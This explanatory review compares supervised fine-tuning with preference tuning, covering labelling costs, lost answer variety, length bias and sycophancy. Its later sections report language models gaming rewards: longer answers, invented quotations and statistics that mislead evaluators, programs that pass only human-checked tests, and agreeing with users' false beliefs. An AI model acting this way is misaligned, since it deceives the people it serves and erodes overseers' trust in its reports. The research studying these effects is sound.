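Besides testing variants of DPO, Li compared DPO with SFT at four model sizes. Li ran both methods in one training program, OXRL, with the same starting models, optimizer and number of steps, and again tested the results on school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model size | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
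| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

SFT led by 5.3 points at 1.5B parameters, but DPO led by 7.5 points at 7B, so the result at the smaller size did not predict which method would do better at the larger one.

The experiment provides little evidence about human preferences, though, because its preference pairs consisted of the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. SFT used the dataset's worked solutions to the same problems, and this difference in training text may explain the reversal. A small model can learn a lot from worked solutions, but a 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain little from copying them and more from learning which of its own attempts to favour.

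Li started from Qwen models that were already instruction-tuned, so the table shows what more SFT or DPO adds to a finished assistant. Most of the earlier experiments started from a base model or a plain SFT model.

Formatting also accounts for part of the results. The table uses strict marking, which requires the final answer in a particular form. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% when the program accepted other formats. At 7B, lenient marking would raise the SFT model's score by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%, and lower the score of SimPO, the best method at that size, by 4.9 points, to 80.9%. SimPO's lead over SFT would shrink from 9.4 points to less than one. DPO's lead over SFT may also shrink, since Li found that DPO followed the format almost as reliably as SimPO.

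The 1.5B scores are averages over three random seeds, with a spread of about 0.6 points. At 7B, a bug fed the data in the same order for every seed, so those scores amount to one run each. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the full network. LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal, because SFT scored higher than DPO at 3B both with and without it. Using the same learning rate for every method may have skewed the comparison, since SFT and DPO often work best at different rates.

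### What a demonstration and a comparison cost

Equal numbers of examples do not mean equal cost. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour and spent $3,000 on 10,000 comparisons, or 30 cents each. At that wage, 30 cents buys about 50 seconds of work, enough to choose between two short answers but not to write a good one. If a good answer takes ten minutes, the same $3,000 would buy about 860 demonstrations.

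Nobody knows whether 860 carefully written answers would have improved AlpacaFarm's SFT model more than the 10,000 comparisons did. The experiment looks quite feasible, since 860 answers is close to the size of LIMA's whole training set.

The closest published substitute is *Balancing the Budget*, by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025). They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs in different proportions, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each mixture with SFT followed by DPO. They did this separately for summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, in more than 1,000 training runs, including those on smaller models.

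With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures contained mostly preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, of which 25% were demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, of which 75% were demonstrations. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

Skipping SFT worked badly. In mathematics, the base model often answered with only a number, and DPO alone did not teach it to show its reasoning in the required format. Spending a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised performance on GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Preference pairs seem much better at improving a way of answering that the model already has than at teaching it a new one.

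Raghavendra and colleagues converted their results from numbers of examples to monetary budgets, using hypothetical prices at which a demonstration cost between one-fifth and ten times as much as a comparison. Pure SFT performed best only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. For the mathematics data, GPT-4o had generated both kinds of example, at 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per comparison.

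For human work, they cite earlier projects that paid $0.50 to $1.00 per written example and $0.67 per comparison. By these figures, the two cost about the same, but the price per written example comes from a project that collected examples for benchmarks, not full chat answers. Comparison prices also vary widely. Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 works out at about $5.60 each, nearly 19 times what Dubois and colleagues paid, so a developer's own prices could easily change which mixture is best.

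The demonstrations also varied in quality. For summarization, Raghavendra and colleagues again used summaries that Reddit users had written for free, and measured success by how often the model beat such summaries. SFT therefore had the same disadvantage as in OpenAI's 2020 study. More expensive demonstrations might have improved SFT's results relative to preference tuning, but the rescaled prices can't be used to estimate by how much.

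### Learning from bad answers and from the model's own samples

If preference tuning still does better with equal data, this could be because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones, because it trains on the model's own samples, or because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied the first two explanations by sorting the common methods as follows.

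| Method | Trains on fresh samples from the model | Makes bad answers less likely directly |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's best samples | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | No | No |

They compared methods from these groups on simple artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and full language models trained with the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback data. Methods with either feature generally did better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of preferred answers, and a method with both could do better than a method with one.

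Their explanation is that SFT raises the probability of every good answer in its data at once, so each gains only a little and bad answers lose probability slowly. Methods that use fresh samples or directly lower the probability of bad answers can quickly move most of the probability to a few high-reward answers.

How much this matters depends on the starting model. Tajwar and colleagues found that supervised training on a fixed set can be enough if the model already gives good answers most of the time. The other methods help most when the model rarely gives the answers people want. This fits AlpacaFarm, where crowdworkers liked long answers and the SFT model seldom wrote them.

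Including bad answers in the training data does not seem to help on its own. Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on both answers in each pair, with a marker in front of each to show whether raters had chosen it. They then prompted the model with the marker for chosen answers. With simulated raters, this method won 32.4% of its comparisons, compared with 36.7% for the SFT model.

The model's own samples are not enough by themselves either. Suppose that a developer lowers the probability of everything the model writes, without judging whether it is any good. The effects cancel out on average, because an answer's probability can fall only if others rise, and the probabilities always sum to one. In symbols, for a model $\pi$,

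$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = 0$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which the weights must change to make an answer more likely. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used this fact to analyse a method called SPIN, which treats demonstrations as winners and the model's own samples as losers. They proved that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same update, on average, as ordinary SFT. In that version, training on the model's own samples makes no difference unless something separates the good ones from the bad.

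### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues also investigated why training on fresh samples beats training on a fixed set of pairs. This advantage is puzzling because the reward model that scores the fresh samples gets all its information about raters from those same pairs, and passing data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any. The researchers proved that if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, and training is perfect, both methods produce the same final model.

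In practice the routes gave different results. The team trained Pythia models on OpenAI's summarization data and used the DPO loss throughout, so that details specific to PPO could not affect the outcome. They trained one version on the original human pairs. For the other, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and the team used the best and worst for DPO. Both versions started from the same SFT checkpoint and took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on the SFT model's summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the team used all of the human data or only a fraction.

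They then tested several explanations:

- More prompts might help. But adding the posts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of posts, barely changed the win rate.
- The reward model might benefit more from the variety in OpenAI's pairs, which came from many different models. But when all the pairs came from the SFT model, a round of training on fresh samples still improved a model that had already been through DPO.
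- Reward models might simply predict preferences better. They did, even on pairs like those in the training data, but that only raises the question of why.

The remaining explanation is that scoring a finished summary is easier to learn than writing one token by token, which is close to Shi and colleagues' point about limited data. Meta made a similar argument about human annotators. In support of the explanation, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the language model chose among its summaries nearly as well as reward models of its size.

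If this explanation is right, fresh samples should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. The team first tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. Training on fresh samples then improved the win rate by about one point at most. The team also tried replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of the word-overlap score ROUGE. Predicting that score requires enough information about the reference summary to write it, so judging is again no easier than writing. Fresh samples brought no improvement in this test.

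Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit too. Two-word summaries leave little for the model to discover by sampling. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to rank summaries without seeing the reference they are scored against, so its rankings may have been poor. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against the explanation behind the prediction than against the others they considered.

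The explanation may also apply less to mathematics. Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that recognizing a correct solution takes a more capable reward model than judging chat answers does, so learning to judge first may help less there.

These experiments compare two forms of preference tuning, so they do not measure SFT's disadvantage directly. Adding a branch that fine-tunes on the best of the 25 summaries and ignores the worst could do so. If that branch matched DPO on fresh samples, a supervised loss would be sufficient once a reward model had chosen the training text. AlpacaFarm's version of this method gained only 1.4 points over SFT, but it used a single round of training and a reward model that people often disagreed with.

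## What preference ratings can miss

Most of the gains described so far are in ratings by people or language models. Several groups have also compared models on things these ratings may miss, such as how varied a model's answers are and whether readers notice its mistakes. Preference-tuned models mostly keep their lead over SFT models on unfamiliar prompts, but their answers to any one prompt can become nearly identical. Length, confident wording and agreement with the user can all raise ratings without making an answer better. In one widely cited experiment, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, but the experiment had serious flaws.

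### Unfamiliar prompts

A preference-tuned model might do well only on the kind of prompt it was trained on. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by comparing SFT, best-of-16 and PPO versions of LLaMA 7B, judged by GPT-4. They trained one set of models on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles as well. For general instructions, they tested AlpacaFarm's models on two further sets of prompts. Each prompt in the harder set had several steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

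PPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Best-of-16 did better than PPO in summarization but slightly worse on instructions. Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each win rate fell when the prompts became unfamiliar, since a model can win on both kinds of prompt and still be affected just as much by the change. On news articles and the easier instructions, win rates fell by about the same amount for all three methods. PPO's win rate fell clearly less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions, so the abstract's claim that RLHF generalizes better is based largely on that one test.

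The paper includes a small check of GPT-4's judgements, in which two people labelled 25 inputs from each dataset. For news, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the references 24% of the time and SFT's only 8% of the time. The people preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time. Each human figure is based on about 50 labels, so the disagreement with GPT-4 could easily be chance, and OpenAI's raters had clearly liked preference-tuned news summaries better in 2020. The disagreement is still a reason to be cautious about GPT-4's judgements of these summaries.

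### Sixteen summaries of the same post

Kirk and colleagues also had each model write 16 summaries of the same Reddit post, for 500 posts, and measured how much the summaries differed. One measure counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. The other is one minus the average similarity in meaning, as a separate language model scores it. These are the results for OPT 6.7B, an older Meta model:

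| | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same post: variety of wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post: variety of meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Different posts: variety of wording | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different posts: variety of meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The PPO model wrote practically the same summary every time it was given the same post, but still wrote different summaries for different posts. LLaMA 7B showed the same large drop in diversity for single posts, and a small drop across posts. Kirk and colleagues take the drop across posts as evidence of "mode collapse", a drift towards one style whatever the prompt. The OPT results support this interpretation only for the smaller models.

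Some loss of variety follows from the objective that PPO and DPO share. Suppose that an SFT model writes summaries A and B equally often, and that raters prefer A 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the ideal solution raises them to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gives

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

so the tuned model writes A 98% of the time. Two samples from the SFT model differ half the time, and two from the tuned model differ about 3% of the time. Four raters in ten liked B better, and they will hardly ever see it.

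Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties made summaries less varied and generally worse. The formula predicts that a stronger penalty would restore some variety, so it can't explain this result, and Kirk and colleagues don't offer an explanation. Something about how PPO trains in practice probably also reduces variety.

How much the loss of variety matters depends on the use. It doesn't affect someone who wants a single summary, but it matters a lot to someone who wants ten story ideas. It also matters a lot to a developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best, because choosing among 16 nearly identical answers improves the result very little.

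However, this finding comes from one task. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models, though they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. "Diversity" may also be too broad a term, since *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

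### A reward for length and nothing else

In AlpacaFarm, PPO more than doubled the length of the answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of PPO's gain over SFT a developer could get by rewarding length alone. They used 7B LLaMA models and three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack Exchange), and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). In place of a reward model they used this formula:

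$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer scored 0.64 and a 156-token answer scored 1, regardless of content.

The judges were language models set up to imitate AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. The table shows how often they preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

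| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward doesn't assess the quality of answers, yet it did about as well as the learned reward models. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT samples (last row) was longer than the length-trained model's answer but gained almost nothing. A preference for long answers among the judges therefore can't fully explain the result, and training for length must have changed something else too.

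Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible because it discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. The results without the penalty support this. Another possibility is that PPO makes the model's answers less random, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, and that less random answers contain fewer mistakes. Nobody has tested this second explanation here.

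The result fits poorly with AlpacaFarm, where PPO with noisy labels made answers longer but did no better than SFT. Two of Singhal and colleagues' three experiments started from AlpacaFarm's SFT model. The results may differ because people rated the AlpacaFarm answers, while language models rated these. The study's main limitation is its reliance on simulated judges. It shows how easily they can mistake the effects of a length reward for those of learned preferences, but people might not have rated the answers as highly.

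### Where the length bias comes from

The preference labels favoured longer answers only mildly, choosing them in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack Exchange and 63% in RLCD. But when Singhal and colleagues had reward models score eight answers to the same prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned very little from most pairs. In most of the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

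PPO then exploited the bias. To see how much, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how far the reward rose within each group. These within-group gains made up 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The 2% figure is unreliable because few SFT and PPO answers on WebGPT had similar lengths. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%.

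Improving the reward model sometimes helped, and preference tuning can evidently make answers both better and shorter. When the team rebalanced the Stack Exchange data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. The judges preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. By the odds conversion, the rebalanced model's answers would beat the SFT model's about 65% of the time.

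The same fix failed on the WebGPT and RLCD datasets. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy to 53%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, and the resulting model lost to one trained with standard PPO.

A second fix added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different question. This weakened the link with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The tuned model beat standard PPO on Stack Exchange, lost to it on RLCD, and tied with it on WebGPT while using 139 tokens per answer instead of 230. On WebGPT, the judges did not prefer standard PPO's answers even though they were about 90 tokens longer and the judges may favour length.

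### Correcting the score instead

An evaluator can also leave the model alone and correct the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark behind many of the scores in the open recipes. They fitted a relative of the regression that OpenAI used for summaries:

$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

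The $\theta$ terms measure the general strength of the model $m$ and its opponent $b$. The middle term is the effect of length, where $s$ is the typical spread in length differences. The tanh function makes each further increase in the length difference count for less. The last term allows for prompts on which the opponent is unusually strong or weak. Setting the middle term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

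Before the length correction, a version of GPT-4 Turbo scored from 22.9% to 64.3% against its own standard answers, depending on whether the prompt asked it to be concise or detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Open models that had gone through RLHF dropped furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some of their apparent quality came from longer answers. Dubois and colleagues think developers may have tuned their models to exploit the benchmark.

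Correcting scores for length treats padding and useful detail alike, so it probably removes some credit for useful detail. For an older version of GPT-4, the gap in scores between prompts asking for concise answers and prompts asking for detailed ones was 14 points before the correction and 12 after. Some length bias may remain, or the concise answers may have left things out.

Evidence from human raters also suggests that some extra length helps. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers rated longer answers higher, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. That looks more like a reasonable preference for complete answers than a bias, though these raters had other weaknesses.

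### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether style affects how many errors people notice. They told five models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality, and neither group saw these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

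| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in those answers, compared with more than half as many in cautious ones. Complicated language had no such effect.

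The true error rates are uncertain because the figures come from about 60 answers per style, or roughly 6, 12 and 14 errors, and because the researchers wrote the style instructions themselves. The gap between the two columns is large enough that I expect it to remain in a bigger sample.

Crowdworkers' quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would presumably learn to favour assertive answers. Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve this, because crowdworkers also marked answers down for factual errors when the answers belonged to a different question, even though their facts were no less true.

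The study provides little evidence about how preference tuning changes a model, because it has no supervised-only baseline. At equal rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. But the two models differ in size, pretraining and developer, and Command was also trained on preference scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

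A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT models with the same models after PPO in three settings. In two of them, Llama 2 7B answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. These two settings used different reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the third setting, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. That reward involves no preference judgements, though it roughly matched how people in a pilot study checked programs.

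Thirty-five freelancers then judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Setting | Rise in answers people accepted | Wrong answers accepted, SFT | Wrong answers accepted, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
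| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the PPO model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The PPO models backed up wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed every test the students thought of.

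Hosking and colleagues suggested that trained raters with an incentive to be accurate might do better than ordinary crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators come fairly close to that description, since they had relevant experience, did warm-up exercises and earned more for correct decisions. But they lacked time, as a story of about 5,000 tokens takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Neither study trained one model on expert labels and another on crowd labels, a comparison that would settle the question.

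### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model rarely received enough of the story to answer the question. The program cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, that left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, so the model usually had to guess. The reward models had no access to the story, so they could only judge whether the argument sounded good. Under these conditions, PPO was unlikely to teach the model anything except persuasion.

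Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used the Arena reward model, this time with Llama 3.1, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment. The model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning must therefore also have contributed to the original result.

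The programming setting had a milder version of the same problem. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story on purpose because people with little time can't check long documents either. The second point is somewhat persuasive as a description of hurried raters. But the original paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention that the model wasn't given most of the story, so its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

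The critique also leaves part of the question open, because it covers only one of the three settings and includes no human evaluation. The corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has checked whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

Wen and colleagues' most useful result may be from a control run in which they rewarded the model for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The danger comes from rewarding plausible answers whether or not they are correct. Reinforcement learning by itself doesn't seem to produce misleading answers.

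### Agreeing with the user

Flattery, or sycophancy, is another way to please a rater without being right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference tuning makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$. For the ideal solution that PPO and DPO aim at, the probability changes by

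$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that agree, $m_0$ is the average over answers that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers.

A slight bias among raters can greatly increase how often a model agrees with a false belief. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before tuning will agree 65% of the time afterwards. If it started at 1%, it will end at only 7%. Tuning therefore does the most damage where the model's answers were already mixed, and less where it almost always answered correctly.

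With light tuning, only average rewards matter, so flattery increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With heavy tuning, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, so flattery can increase even when corrections score higher on average. Best-of-N has the same weakness because it also favours the answers that the reward model scores highest. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted how a model's behaviour would change.

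Their analysis attributes the gap to bias in the people who label the data. The earlier results for Olmo 3 complicate that explanation, because the strong-versus-weak pairs that raised its sycophancy most were built without a judge. Larger models may agree with users more often. If so, training on these pairs would reward agreement even though no one had preferred it, and better raters would not fix the problem.

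Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before tuning, while keeping it as close as possible to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced. To use this penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to recognize when a user is wrong. Otherwise, the model could learn to contradict users who are right.
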